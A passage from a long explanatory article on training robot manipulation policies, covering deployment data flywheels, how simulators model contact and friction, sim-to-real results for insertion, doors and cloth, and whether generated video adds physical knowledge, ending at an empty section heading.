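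Ambi's 22 years of data cover more than 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each. The company collected them over four years, the equivalent of five or six machines running day and night. At that pace, collecting the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's comparison with language models would take about 18,000 years, or 18 years with a fleet a thousand times larger. In November 2025, Generalist was collecting data about 11 times as fast as Ambi had, but Ambi's customers were paying for the work that produced its data.

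Besides speed, narrowness is a difficulty, because a robot learns little about handling towels from handling parcels. The Polish warehouse robotics company Nomagic accepts this narrowness and argues that robots should master some jobs before becoming general. It compares recordings of working robots to the internet, which was also a by-product of people doing other things, and complains that companies throw most of the recordings away. But a warehouse robot can record only what happens in a warehouse, so its recordings cover far less than the internet, where people wrote about nearly everything.

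*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* raises the related objection that most of a deployed robot's recordings show it doing what it can already do, because nobody will use a robot until it is highly reliable. Driving is an exception because that one task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost indefinitely. Even there, Tesla's millions of miles of recordings were not enough on their own to produce a fully driverless taxi, and the company also needed recordings of people intervening when the car went wrong.

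Judging by Ambi's figures, a large fleet can partly make up for this. Each of its machines drops a parcel a few times an hour. Assuming three drops an hour and about seven seconds per parcel, a machine drops roughly one parcel in 170, which adds up to more than half a million failures over 100 million parcels. That is a large collection of difficult cases for parcel sorting, but it wouldn't include any of the mistakes a robot makes when folding clothes.

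Goldberg also prefers engineering because he considers movement so difficult. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that language is a one-dimensional sequence of words, whereas a robot hand may have 20 joints that move independently. With ten possible positions for each joint, the hand has 10²⁰ possible poses, and there are far more ways to move between them. A model that needed examples throughout this space could never have enough. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words also allows about 10⁸⁶ different strings of 20 words, and language models learned to write after seeing only a tiny fraction of them. The amount of data a robot needs depends on how regular useful movements are, which can't be inferred from the number of joints.

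Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem is the most practical objection to the flywheel, because robots need data before they are good enough to collect more through deployment. He still values deployment, and told Fortune (2026) that the first company to deploy robots widely would win because the robots' work would supply the data to improve them. His company, Skild AI, says that deployment has "no substitute", and its experience with cooking shows how far a first success can be from a reliable product. The team took a week to get its robot to cook one egg, and another two months to make it work consistently with different eggs and in different setups. Skild uses simulation and human video to make robots good enough to deploy, whereas Goldberg uses engineering. Ambi has shown that engineering can start a flywheel for one job, handling parcels, but nobody has shown that such a flywheel can spread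 to most manual work.

Levine proposes deploying robots sooner by keeping people involved. He told Patel that a company can deploy a robot earlier if it narrows the job, and that many household mistakes, unlike mistakes in driving, are minor enough to correct and learn from. While developing π0.5, his team found that a person could help the robot improve without taking over the controls, by standing beside it and telling it which object to pick up next. According to an interview with Levine on Automated, robots learn most from tasks slightly beyond their current ability. A paying customer usually wants a robot to stay within its ability, so a company that relies on deployment for data may have to set aside some robots for harder, unpaid work. The spoken instructions worked only once π0.5 was fairly competent, a level it had reached through teleoperation.

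## Does simulated contact match real contact?

Levine expects a large policy to detect that a simulated mug slides differently from a real one. How much this difference matters depends on the task. A robot can learn to put a banana in a bowl from a simulator that gets contact roughly right, as MolmoBot did. Errors in a simulator's physics should do the most harm in *contact-rich manipulation*, which includes tasks that depend on forces throughout, such as plugging in a cable or turning an object between the fingers.

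### How a simulator computes contact

A simulator advances in short time steps, often around a hundredth of a second or less. In each step, it finds which shapes are touching or overlapping, calculates the forces between them, and uses those forces to update every velocity and position (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023, *Contact Models in Robotics*).

For rigid objects, the forces at each point of contact have to satisfy two conditions:

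$$0 \le f_n \;\perp\; v_n \ge 0, \qquad \lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n$$

- f_n is the force pushing the two surfaces apart, and v_n is the speed at which they separate. The symbol ⊥ means that at least one of the two must be zero.
- f_t is the friction force along the surface.
- μ is the friction coefficient.

The first condition is that surfaces can push but not pull, cannot pass through each other, and stop pushing once they separate. The second is Coulomb's law, which limits friction to a fixed fraction of the force pressing the surfaces together. If friction within that limit can hold the surfaces still, they stick. Otherwise they slide, and friction opposes the motion at the limit.

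These conditions are hard to solve together. The program needs to know which contacts will slide to calculate the forces, but the forces determine which contacts slide. A hand holding a cube has many contacts, and each affects the others. Simulators therefore use approximations. Some replace the circular limit on friction with a square one, which makes friction up to 41% stronger along the diagonals. MuJoCo and Drake, two simulators popular with researchers, keep the circle but let sliding surfaces push on each other across a small gap. The gap equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a time step of 1/120 of a second, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 10 centimetres a second, the gap is about 0.4 millimetres. Another common approximation makes contacts slightly springy, which *CLASH* (2026) says is fast to compute but inevitably lets objects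 sink into each other.

The time step also limits accuracy. In a step of 1/120 of a second, a peg moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 0.8 millimetres, but a tight industrial fit leaves only about 0.02 millimetres of clearance. The peg can therefore be inside the wall of the hole before the program detects a collision.

The equations for contact forces sometimes have several solutions. When rigid fingers grip a rigid block, they can press harder against each other without moving it, so many combinations of forces produce the same motion. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) discuss how the solver, which calculates the forces, selects one combination. A simulated object can therefore move correctly while the forces on the fingertips are wrong, which is a problem for a policy that learns from touch.

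### Friction, touch and motors

Better equations would still need the right friction coefficient, which is difficult to measure and changes with wear. The rule that decided whether a gripper would drop a slippery mug applies to any object of weight mg held between two fingers, where N is the force with which each finger squeezes:

$$2\mu N \ge mg \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

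A 0.5-kilogram object weighs 4.9 newtons. To hold it between two fingers, a gripper must press with 4.9 newtons per finger if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, and 7.0 newtons if it is 0.35. A policy that had learned to use 5.5 newtons would drop the object at 0.35. A policy trained on coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 would use about 8.2 newtons, the force needed at 0.3. That is safe for a box but would crush a soft fruit.

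A robot with force sensors in its fingertips can avoid this trade-off by gripping gently at first and measuring friction as it begins to lift. If a finger pressing with 6 newtons starts to slip when it carries 2.1 newtons of the weight, the coefficient of friction is 2.1 ÷ 6, or 0.35, and the robot can tighten its grip to just over 7 newtons. It can hold a less slippery fruit with less force.

A policy needs realistic touch signals to learn this in simulation. Real fingertips flatten against an object, but most simulated ones are rigid. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-controlled robot hands, attributes policies' failure to use touch partly to simplified shapes and missing material properties in simulation.

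Motors cause further errors. Gears have *backlash*, a little free play that delays a joint when its motor changes direction. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues add in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) that limbs bend under load and a draining battery reduces the torque available to the joints. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modelling can often reduce errors in a robot's shape, joint limits and calibration, but delays, friction and deformation are harder to eliminate.

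A simulator with all these faults can still produce a useful policy. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish errors in the simulation from the performance a policy loses because of them. They point out that a policy can transfer well if it tolerates the errors. Only trials on real robots can show how well a policy transfers.

### Insertion and assembly

MolmoBot's developers considered tight-fitting parts hard to simulate, so they wanted people to concentrate on those. Six months later, *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reported policies that learned entirely in simulation to push pegs into holes with 0.02 millimetres of clearance. One version trained with readings from fingertip force sensors and another with positions alone. Each made 20 attempts per shape on a real Franka arm.

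| Shape of peg | With force sensing | Positions only |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Hexagon | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Triangle | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| L-shape | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All | 75 of 80 | 45 of 80 |

For touch, the policy received just three numbers giving the direction and strength of the force, instead of a detailed map of pressure across the fingertip. In each training attempt, the simulator multiplied the force by a random factor, and in some attempts it set the force to zero. The policy therefore couldn't depend on exact values, which the simulator was likely to get wrong. The direction of a push is easier to simulate, and the robot can use it to work out which way to move when the peg catches on the rim.

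Ma and colleagues also gave the robot false hole positions, up to three millimetres off. With force sensing, it succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, compared with 31 without, and its average peak force fell from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons. In their final test, a policy trained only on a hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts across eight unfamiliar tasks, including USB plugs, meshing gears and connectors from electric car batteries.

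These experiments test contact almost separately from vision. The gripper already held each part, and a person had recorded the hole's position by guiding the arm to it, so the robot needed no camera. The results show that simulated contact between rigid parts can be accurate enough for very tight fits if the robot can detect its errors by touch. The experiments didn't test whether the robot could find the hole by itself.

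Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) attempted more of the task in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot, an arm with a two-fingered gripper, had to find a part with cameras, pick it up and fit it into place. Their method, OmniReset, makes accidental success more likely by starting simulated attempts at many points, such as with the gripper near the part, with the part already in its grip, or with the peg halfway into the hole. The robot learns the last stage first and works backwards, without human demonstrations or a separate reward for each task.

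The team first trained policies that received the exact position of every object. They recorded 80,000 simulated attempts by these policies and used the recordings to train other policies that relied on camera images.

| Policy and test | Peg into hole | Screwing in a table leg | Drawer into cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Cameras, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
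| Cameras, real robot | 35 of 41 (85%) | 31 of 55 (56%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Cameras, real robot, first try | 9 of 41 (22%) | 24 of 55 (44%) | 3 of 52 (6%) |

The drop between the first two rows is what the policies lost by having to learn from images. Inaccurate physics played no part, because both tests used the simulator. The real robot scored higher than the simulated one with the peg and the leg, but its attempts were judged more leniently. The team counted a real attempt as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop the peg and try again. Even so, success with the drawer fell from 84% to 15%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to small errors in controlling the arm, since the robot has to flip the drawer over and a slightly wrong push ruins the movement.

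Some tricks that worked in simulation failed on the real robot. One policy turned the peg by pressing it against the back of the hole, and another dropped the peg above the hole and caught it at a better angle. Both depended on details of contact or timing that the simulator did not reproduce. The team trained several policies and picked the one that performed best when random errors were added to its commands. The team found that this test, which needs no real robot, predicted real performance well.

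They also changed the real workspace to suit the policy. They laid down a soft silicone mat, fixed the hole and tabletop in place because they never moved in the simulator, and raised the work surface to line up with the drawer. If the robot pushed hard enough to dislodge a fixture, they left that attempt out of the results. The figures therefore come from a prepared workstation and would probably be lower on an ordinary table.

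### Hands with fingers

OpenAI's robot hand, which turned the faces of a Rubik's cube in 2019, is the best-known early success of training in simulation. OpenAI's work on hands also gave other laboratories a standard test, turning a cube in the hand to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target. Researchers have since moved on to other tasks and, increasingly, to other training methods. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learned methods for multi-fingered hands. In 2023, 13 were trained in simulation and 4 on human demonstrations. By 2025, 22 of 34 were trained on demonstrations. This shift may partly reflect better teleoperation equipment and the fashion for vision-language-action models, so it doesn't prove that simulation failed.

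Success rates in this field are hard to compare because only 70 of the 113 papers report the number of trials, and no two define success the same way. Researchers also rarely check the simulated contact. Abuelsamen found that papers reporting how far the fingers sink into an object did not measure this depth in the simulation that produced the motion.

*Play2Perfect* (2026) reports tests of a multi-fingered hand that was trained with no real data to pick up parts, turn them to the right angle and assemble them. The hand inserted a part in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 millimetres of clearance, 9 of 10 with two millimetres and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. It fitted a beam in 16 of 20 attempts and completed the next step in 12 of those 16. It inserted a table leg in 7 of 10 attempts and screwed it in five times.

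The project recorded the causes of all 18 failures in its 60 attempts. The vision system lost track of the object in four, the hand dropped the object in eight, and six ran out of time. Only three of the drops happened while the hand was turning the object, and the other five happened during insertion. Inaccurate vision, rather than a physical failure, may have caused some of the drops, because the fingers hide the object from the camera during the last few millimetres of insertion. The hand managed only much looser fits than Ma and colleagues' gripper, but it also had to pick up each part and track it by camera.

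### Doors

A door is easier to simulate than a cable because its hinge and handle can each move in only one way. The robot still has to deal with a spring in the handle, a latch that suddenly releases and a heavy panel that pushes back. MolmoBot's mobile robot opened a door in only two of nine trials. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success with DoorMan, a policy that controls a Unitree G1 humanoid using an ordinary colour camera and the state of its joints.

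The team generated simulated doors with different handles, sizes and weights, hinged on either side and opening in either direction. They varied the handle's maximum resistance from 1 to 3 newton-metres and the hinge's from 20 to 30. They trained a first policy by reinforcement learning, with full access to the door's position and the forces on the hands. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first from camera images, and improved it with further training in the simulator.

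On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for beginners using the same control system. It was also up to 31.7% faster. Xue and colleagues don't say how many real attempts these percentages represent, so the lead over the experts may be due to chance. The operators often misjudged the door springs because they could not feel them. In this case, simulated contact taught the robot to handle forces that teleoperated demonstrations would have conveyed badly.

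When colours, textures and lighting did not vary during training, the policy opened 5% to 20% of unfamiliar simulated doors, depending on the type. With full variation it opened 81% to 86%. Each figure comes from 120 trials. A team that trained without this variation and saw its robot fail on a real door could easily have blamed the simulated hinge instead of the lack of visual variety.

### Cloth

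Cloth is hard to simulate because it has no fixed shape and touches itself as well as the table and the gripper, but some policies now transfer to real robots without real training data for the task. *FabricBench* (2026) fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 only on simulated demonstrations of six two-armed cloth tasks, then tested it on a real robot 20 times per task. Without that fine-tuning, π0.5 never succeeded. The order of difficulty in simulation nearly matched the order in reality, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which for six tasks means that one neighbouring pair was swapped. A developer could therefore use the simulator to predict which tasks will be difficult, though the success rates may differ.

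*RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026) measured how much performance drops between simulation and real garments. Its policies unfold crumpled clothes by spinning them with one robot arm. On eight real garments not used in training, the first attempt achieved 71% coverage, only 3.3 percentage points less than with unfamiliar garments in simulation.

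Other results are less encouraging. *Instant-Fold* (2026) also folded eight unfamiliar garments without real training data, but its common failures involved both physics and vision. A stiff garment's edges stuck out instead of drooping as they did in simulation, some clothes slid on a slippery table, and the gripper sometimes lost its hold. The vision failures occurred when the robot's arms blocked the camera, the camera shifted on its mount, or the software misidentified the cloth's outline.

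*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition and reports a gap between simulation and reality "far too large for zero-shot transfer". Its developer had spent about three months on the simulated round and little more than a week on the real one. Garment physics and backlash both differed from the simulator, but he was fairly confident that much of the problem was visual. Shrinking the simulated images in two steps instead of one, a change almost invisible to a person, reduced the policy's success even in simulation. A policy that sensitive would struggle with a real camera even if the simulated cloth moved exactly like real cloth.

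### Measuring the real robot

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends diagnosing a simulator's faults by sending identical commands to the simulated and real robots and comparing the results. This test leaves out the policy and its cameras. If the real arm overshoots or a real part jams when the simulated one does not, the simulator's physics needs work. If both robots move alike but the policy still fails, the cause is more likely to be the images or a situation missing from training. The simulator's success test can also be wrong, for example if it passes a plug that has reached the right depth but would not stay in its socket.

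*System identification* means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces measurements of the real system. Yin and colleagues ran their robot arm through test movements at a wide range of speeds, then searched for the values of joint friction, inertia and motor delay that best reproduced them. The typical error in the joint angles fell from about seven degrees to under two. This required only recordings of the arm's own movement, not demonstrations, and the results apply to every task the arm performs. But the remaining error was still large enough to spoil the drawer task, and a drawer's friction can't be measured from the movements of an arm that isn't touching it.

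Making the simulation more accurate also made learning harder. When Yin and colleagues trained policies with the measured joint friction from the start, the simulated robot struggled to explore and often learned nothing useful. They had to train with frictionless joints first and introduce the measured friction gradually.

### Rebuilding the real scene

Another approach, called *real-to-sim-to-real*, copies a particular place into the simulator, trains a policy there and then runs it on the real robot. The amount of real data needed depends on how much of the scene has to be exact. *SimFoundry*, by Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, builds the copy from a single video by separating the objects, making a three-dimensional model of each and assigning them physical properties. In one demonstration, a policy trained in such a copy succeeded 96% of the time on the real robot and 100% of the time in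 simulation.

A video of an undisturbed scene shows what a mug looks like but not how heavy or slippery it is, so the software has to estimate its weight and friction. Simulations built from such video are still useful for comparing policies. Across one team's tests, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.91, but the two rates for an individual task could differ considerably. DreamZero succeeded 28% of the time in one simulated task and 16% in the real one.

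World Labs, which acquired the simulation start-up SceniX in July 2026, makes the most ambitious claims. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that learned five tasks entirely in rebuilt scenes and then ran on real robots for an hour without human help. The tasks were routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging a cable, moving test tubes, picking single markers out of clutter, and doing the same with pencils. Cords and cables bend and rub against surfaces, so the first two tasks are hard tests of simulated contact. The company gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, and an hour without help could include many failed grasps and retries.

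World Labs says the policies used "zero real-world training data", but the method still needs real recordings to build the simulator. The company captures the robot, the sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task, then checks each simulated copy by replaying the same commands in the simulator and in the real world. Using real data this way could be worthwhile, because one captured task can produce thousands of variations and serve several robots. The company doesn't say how many demonstrations each task takes.

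It has published more detail about using the copies for testing. It tested each version of a policy in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, on a task in which one arm hands a cube to the other. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. But handing over a rigid cube is much simpler than routing a cord, so this result doesn't show that the simulated cords are equally reliable.

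### Correcting the simulator with real data

Measuring parameters works only if the simulator already has the right kind of contact. *ConCent* (2026) argues that neither fitted parameters nor domain randomization can make up for contacts in the wrong places. If a simulator represents a two-pin plug as a solid block, no friction coefficient will make the plug fit the socket. *ConCent* uses one real demonstration to identify the contacts that matter, then builds the simulation and the reward around them.

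A developer can also leave the simulator's equations alone and train a network to correct their output. *CLASH* does this for collisions, on the grounds that existing simulators already predict roughly what happens after an impact. The network has less to learn than one that predicts motion from scratch, so it should need less data. But it still needs recordings of real contact, and a correction learned from metal parts may be useless for cloth. The Berkeley agent that simulated a sponge and a rod could correct the rod's weight from a video of one failure, because a single wrong number had caused it. Errors in how a cable twists or a fingertip flattens involve many numbers.

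The effort of collecting real data therefore depends on how many places a robot works in and how many objects it handles. A factory can justify measuring its robot, recording a demonstration and testing the result at each workstation, because the same parts arrive thousands of times. Nobody will measure the friction of every plate and sleeve in a home. A household robot trained in simulation would have to discover such properties by touch while working, as Ma and colleagues' robot did when it felt for the edge of a hole.

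## Does generated video add physical knowledge?

A household robot would have less to learn by touch if a video model had learned from internet footage how plates and sleeves behave and could pass that knowledge on in generated clips. Levine objected that invented experience cannot teach a system anything more about the world, and a theorem from information theory implies nearly the same thing.

### The data processing inequality

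A video model learns from recordings of the world and then generates clips. The clips depend on the world only through the recordings, and the *data processing inequality* limits how much such a chain can carry:

$$W \rightarrow D \rightarrow S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

- W is a fact about the world, such as whether a mug's glaze is slippery.
- D is the model's training data, and S is the set of clips it generates. The arrows mean that, for given training data, W has no further influence on the clips.
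- I(W;D) is the *mutual information* between W and D, the number of bits of uncertainty about W that disappear for someone who has seen D. I(W;S) is the same quantity for someone who has seen only the clips.

The proof is short. The information that D and S together give about W is the same whichever of them comes first:

$$I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D) = I(W;S) + I(W;D \mid S)$$

The second term on the left is zero because the clips add no information about the world beyond what is in the training data. The last term cannot be negative, so I(W;S) cannot exceed I(W;D).

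Suppose the glaze is equally likely to be slippery or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the recordings point to the right answer 90% of the time, they carry about 0.53 bits of information about it. A million clips generated from those recordings carry at most the same 0.53 bits in total. If the model learns the opposite of what the recordings indicate one time in five, the clips are right only 74% of the time and carry about 0.17 bits.

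### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the clips to what the video model's training data contained, but that is far more than a robot's recordings. If R stands for the robot recordings and V for internet footage, the total is:

$$I(W;R,V) = I(W;R) + I(W;V \mid R)$$

A policy trained only on the robot recordings can learn only from the information they contain. Generated clips can also carry some of the information that is in the video model's training footage but not in the recordings. This is how DreamGen could generate videos of ironing when its robot had never ironed. The photograph that starts each clip also adds information, since a picture of an unfamiliar kitchen shows details of that kitchen that were in no training set.

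The theorem also does not account for how hard it is to extract information. A policy cannot directly imitate internet footage. Converting the footage into clips of the right robot, with inferred actions attached, adds no information, but it puts some of the existing information into a form the policy can use.

It is less clear how much of this transferable knowledge is physical. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that video models produce realistic cloth and other soft objects without the simplifications that physics simulators need, but that they still make objects vanish, appear from nowhere or deform impossibly. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) makes a more modest claim for video, that internet video helps a policy generalize while robot demonstrations teach it to act well in the physical world.

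A developer can also add information by testing the clips and discarding the failures, because the test results can come from outside the training data. Each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, but a developer can collect thousands. Their usefulness depends on the test. A trial on a real robot adds facts about the real world, whereas a physics simulator adds what its programmers knew about contact, along with their mistakes. A network trained on the same recordings as the video model adds no new information according to the theorem, although it may still catch errors the video model makes.

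### What a camera does not record

Footage leaves out some physical facts. If a person lifts a milk carton slowly, that may indicate its weight, and an object that slips indicates something about friction. But a photograph of a closed carton doesn't show what is inside, so a model's animation of it rests on a guess about the contents.

Force is the hardest quantity to recover from video. A gripper holding a rigid tin looks the same whether it squeezes with 6 newtons or 20, so more footage of the same kind cannot show which force was used.

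An inferred action can therefore match a clip perfectly and still fail. To squeeze an object, a gripper must be commanded to close slightly past its surface, so a label that recorded only where the fingers stopped would produce too weak a grip to lift the tin. An inverse dynamics model trained on real commands can do better, because it can learn how far past the surface operators usually aim. But it can't adjust that distance for the object's weight, which the video doesn't show.

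Depth causes a similar problem. Suppose a gripper 60 centimetres from the camera appears 100 pixels wide. Moving it two centimetres closer makes it about 103 pixels wide. If a video model draws the gripper three pixels too narrow, no viewer would notice, but the robot may close its fingers behind the pen it was meant to pick up.

Video also often fails to show contact. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which describes a video model built for robotics, gives the example of a gripper lifting a cup. The hand may hide the moment of contact, or that moment may fall between two sampled frames or in footage an editor has cut. The project's captions are meant to describe only what the frames show, so they do not supply the missing contact either. The survey *Physical AI* concludes that collecting data directly may remain more efficient for complex contacts.

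### Tests of physical accuracy

Researchers measure how accurately a video model reproduces physics either by comparing its clips with real footage or by checking them against a physical law. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, revising an existing benchmark of 66 filmed experiments, such as a ball hitting a row of dominoes. The model receives a frame and a description of the set-up, then generates the next five seconds. The scoring program compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real clips.

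Each experiment was filmed twice, and the similarity between the two takes sets the maximum score. If the movement in the two real takes overlaps by 60%, and the generated clip overlaps with the first take by 30%, the clip gets half marks on that measure. A score of 100 means that the model's clips matched the real experiment as closely as a second real take did.

Six models scored between 25 and 35 on the benchmark in the spring of 2026. According to *StrucPhysVideo*, its own model had the highest score of 17 models by mid-September, at 45.5, with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super 2.8 points behind. Scores can change for reasons other than progress. With identical prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored about 41 in a single run in October 2025 and 16 the following April, and better prompts then raised its score to about 27. A clip can also lose points for showing a different but physically possible outcome.

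Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoided that problem by measuring the generated clips directly. They gave eight models 40 tasks and collected 1,280 videos. In the free-fall task, for example, a program tracks a dropped ball and checks whether the distance it has fallen grows with the square of the time, which means it should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7 in successive equal intervals. Animations that obeyed the relevant laws scored 97.5 out of 100 on the physical measurements, so the method works when the physics is right.

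The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8, and Cosmos 3 Super averaged 42.5. Results varied enormously by task:

| Task | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99 | 96 |
| Sliding that does not depend on mass | 98 | 63 |
| A ball rolling without slipping | 76 | 36 |
| An object toppling over an edge | 67 | 27 |
| Free fall | 35 | 27 |
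| Collision of two equal masses | 26 | 15 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15 | 3 |

Even these low scores overstate how well the models reproduce physics. Each score includes 15 points for keeping objects steady and identifiable, whatever the physics, and every free-fall clip earned them. Without those points, the average for the fall itself is roughly 14 to 17 out of 100.

The models did best when the answer was a stable arrangement they must have seen many times, such as level water. They did badly when they had to work out how motion changes, especially in a collision. That is discouraging for robotics, because handling objects largely involves contact. Neither benchmark shows a robot at work, though, and a policy that learns to put cups on shelves may not need clips that show free fall accurately.

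### Looking plausible and predicting the outcome

In the original version of the filmed benchmark, how realistic a model's videos looked was a poor indicator of their physical accuracy. Flow matching helps explain this because it rewards a model for resembling its training clips across the whole picture, and a hand, a table and a steady background fill far more of the picture than the few pixels where a finger meets a cup.

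A robot also needs a different sort of prediction from a viewer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, separate two probabilities:

$$P(o \mid h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(o \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

- h is what the robot has seen and done so far, and o is what it will see next.
- do(a) means that someone sets the robot's actions to a, whether or not a skilled operator would have chosen them.

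The left-hand probability describes what usually happens next in recordings like the ones the model has seen, while the right-hand one describes what a particular action would cause. They differ when the recordings contain mostly successes. An operator who closes the gripper nearly always has the mug between its fingers, so a model can learn that mugs rise after grippers close. Such a model will predict the recordings well, but it will also show a mug rising when the gripper has closed two centimetres to one side of it. A policy trained on such a clip learns to grasp in the wrong place.

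Yu and colleagues point out that a model can also be useful for planning without producing a realistic picture. For clips meant as training data, they think the main question is whether policies improve.

### Grounded-Dreamer

*Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a video model showing a success that would not have happened. When the team replayed the clip's movements in a physics simulator, the gripper was in the wrong place and the attempt failed. Their method uses such replays to decide which clips a policy may learn from.

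The team starts with a few photographs of the real workspace and its objects. Software turns the photographs into three-dimensional models and places them in a simulator, with a simulated camera matching the real one. A language-model agent then writes scripts that perform the task in the simulator, producing 100 to 150 demonstrations per task. The team uses these demonstrations to train the inverse dynamics model and fine-tune NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 video model. Before training, the team blanks out everything except the robot arm and the objects it handles, so that the video model learns the interaction but not the simulator's artificial background.

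To make new data, the team places simulated objects on photographs of the real table, and an image generator makes them look real. The video model animates the result, and the inverse dynamics model infers the actions. The simulator then replays those actions with the objects in the same positions. If the replay completes the task, the team adds the clip to the training set.

The team tested the policies on a real Franka arm with seven tasks, including pressing a button, sweeping up rubbish and slicing a sausage. The table gives average success over 140 trials for two policies, Diffusion Policy and π0.5.

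| Training data for each task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 5 real demonstrations | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 50 checked clips | 42.9% | 55.0% |
| 50 real demonstrations | 53.6% | 63.6% |
| 50 checked clips and a few real demonstrations | 52.9% | 65.7% |

Training on checked clips alone came fairly close to training on 50 real demonstrations, and no one had to steer the robot to make the clips. Real data still did better by about ten percentage points across the two policies, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Adding a few real demonstrations to the clips closed the gap. Those demonstrations were nearly useless on their own, but Jiang and colleagues think they anchor the generated data to the real robot and camera when the two are combined.

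In surroundings that differed from the training data, policies trained on the clips did much better than those trained on real demonstrations. Diffusion Policy succeeded 36.4% of the time with clips and 4.3% with real data (the paper's text gives 7.1%), while π0.5 succeeded 48.6% of the time with clips and 16.4% with real data. The comparison gave the clips an advantage, because the team used the image generator to vary their background, tablecloth and lighting but recorded the real demonstrations without such variety. The team did not try editing the real recordings in the same way.

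These results are weaker evidence of physical knowledge in video models than the name of the method suggests. Almost all the physics came from the simulator, which supplied the movements both networks learned from and determined which clips were good enough. The video model mainly added realism. Policies trained directly on the simulated demonstrations failed nearly every time, while those trained on the same kind of movement in realistic pictures succeeded about half the time. The masking experiment fits this reading. When the team left the simulator's backgrounds in place, the generated scenes were distorted, and success with Diffusion Policy fell from 42.9% to under 1%.

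The simulated baseline was also weak because it used raw simulated images. MolmoBot succeeded with heavily randomized simulated images, which shows that a video model is not the only way to overcome the difference between simulated and real images, although MolmoBot's tasks and quantities of data were very different.

On the two drawer tasks, adding more clips helped up to about 150 per task and made little difference after that. One would expect a plateau when a fixed model keeps producing variations on what it learned in training, but two tasks are too few to establish the cause. The method also needs a working simulation of every scene, which removes much of the convenience of generated video.

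### Checked and unchecked clips

Grounded-Dreamer tested the value of checking generated clips by mixing failed ones into the training data. π0.5 averaged 55.0% when all the clips had passed, 42.1% when 80% had, and 24.3% when half had. Diffusion Policy fell from 42.9% to 32.9% and then 21.4%. The team didn't train a policy on the video model's unfiltered output, so these figures don't show how much the check improved results in practice. They also don't show whether the failed clips harmed training or only replaced good ones.

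*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered data directly. Its check also replays the inferred actions in a simulator, but it needs only a model of the robot, not a copy of the scene. A small network then judges whether the robot moves the same way in the replay and the generated clip. The team trained the network on real recordings, each paired with either its own replay or a replay from another moment or another recording. The check catches wrong action labels but doesn't test whether an object would really have moved as the clip shows.

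The team generated 10,000 clips, used them in pretraining, and tested the resulting policies on 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid. After further training on 300 demonstrations per task, the success rate was 15.4% without generated clips, 22.7% with all of them, and 29.3% with only the clips that passed the filter. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, however, filtering raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%. Good demonstrations evidently made up for most of the harm from bad labels.

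Judging clips by their appearance hardly helped. Kim and colleagues tried two vision-language models that rate whether a video obeys physics, and success stayed at about 23%. To find out why, they inspected 400 clips by hand and found 27 in which the video was fine but the inferred actions did not match it. Their own check rejected 19 of the 27, while one of the vision-language models rejected only one because it assessed the video without the actions.

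The check also helped on real robots. The team generated four candidates for each clip and kept the one whose actions matched best. On three tasks with the ALLEX humanoid, average success was 13.9% with real demonstrations alone, 27.8% with unselected clips and 38.9% with selected ones. For pouring, which no real demonstration showed, the robot succeeded in zero, three and six of 24 trials, respectively. Those numbers are too small to rank the methods on pouring alone, but the order was the same on all five real-robot tasks.

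A simulator can be wrong about contact, so a clip that passes a replay in simulation may still mislead a robot. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) describes a grasp where a simulator predicted that a salt shaker would be lifted and a learned video model predicted that it would stay on the table. Nobody could tell which was right without trying the grasp on a real robot. The project proposes using such disagreements to identify actions that need a closer look before a robot attempts them.

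### Repeated training on generated video

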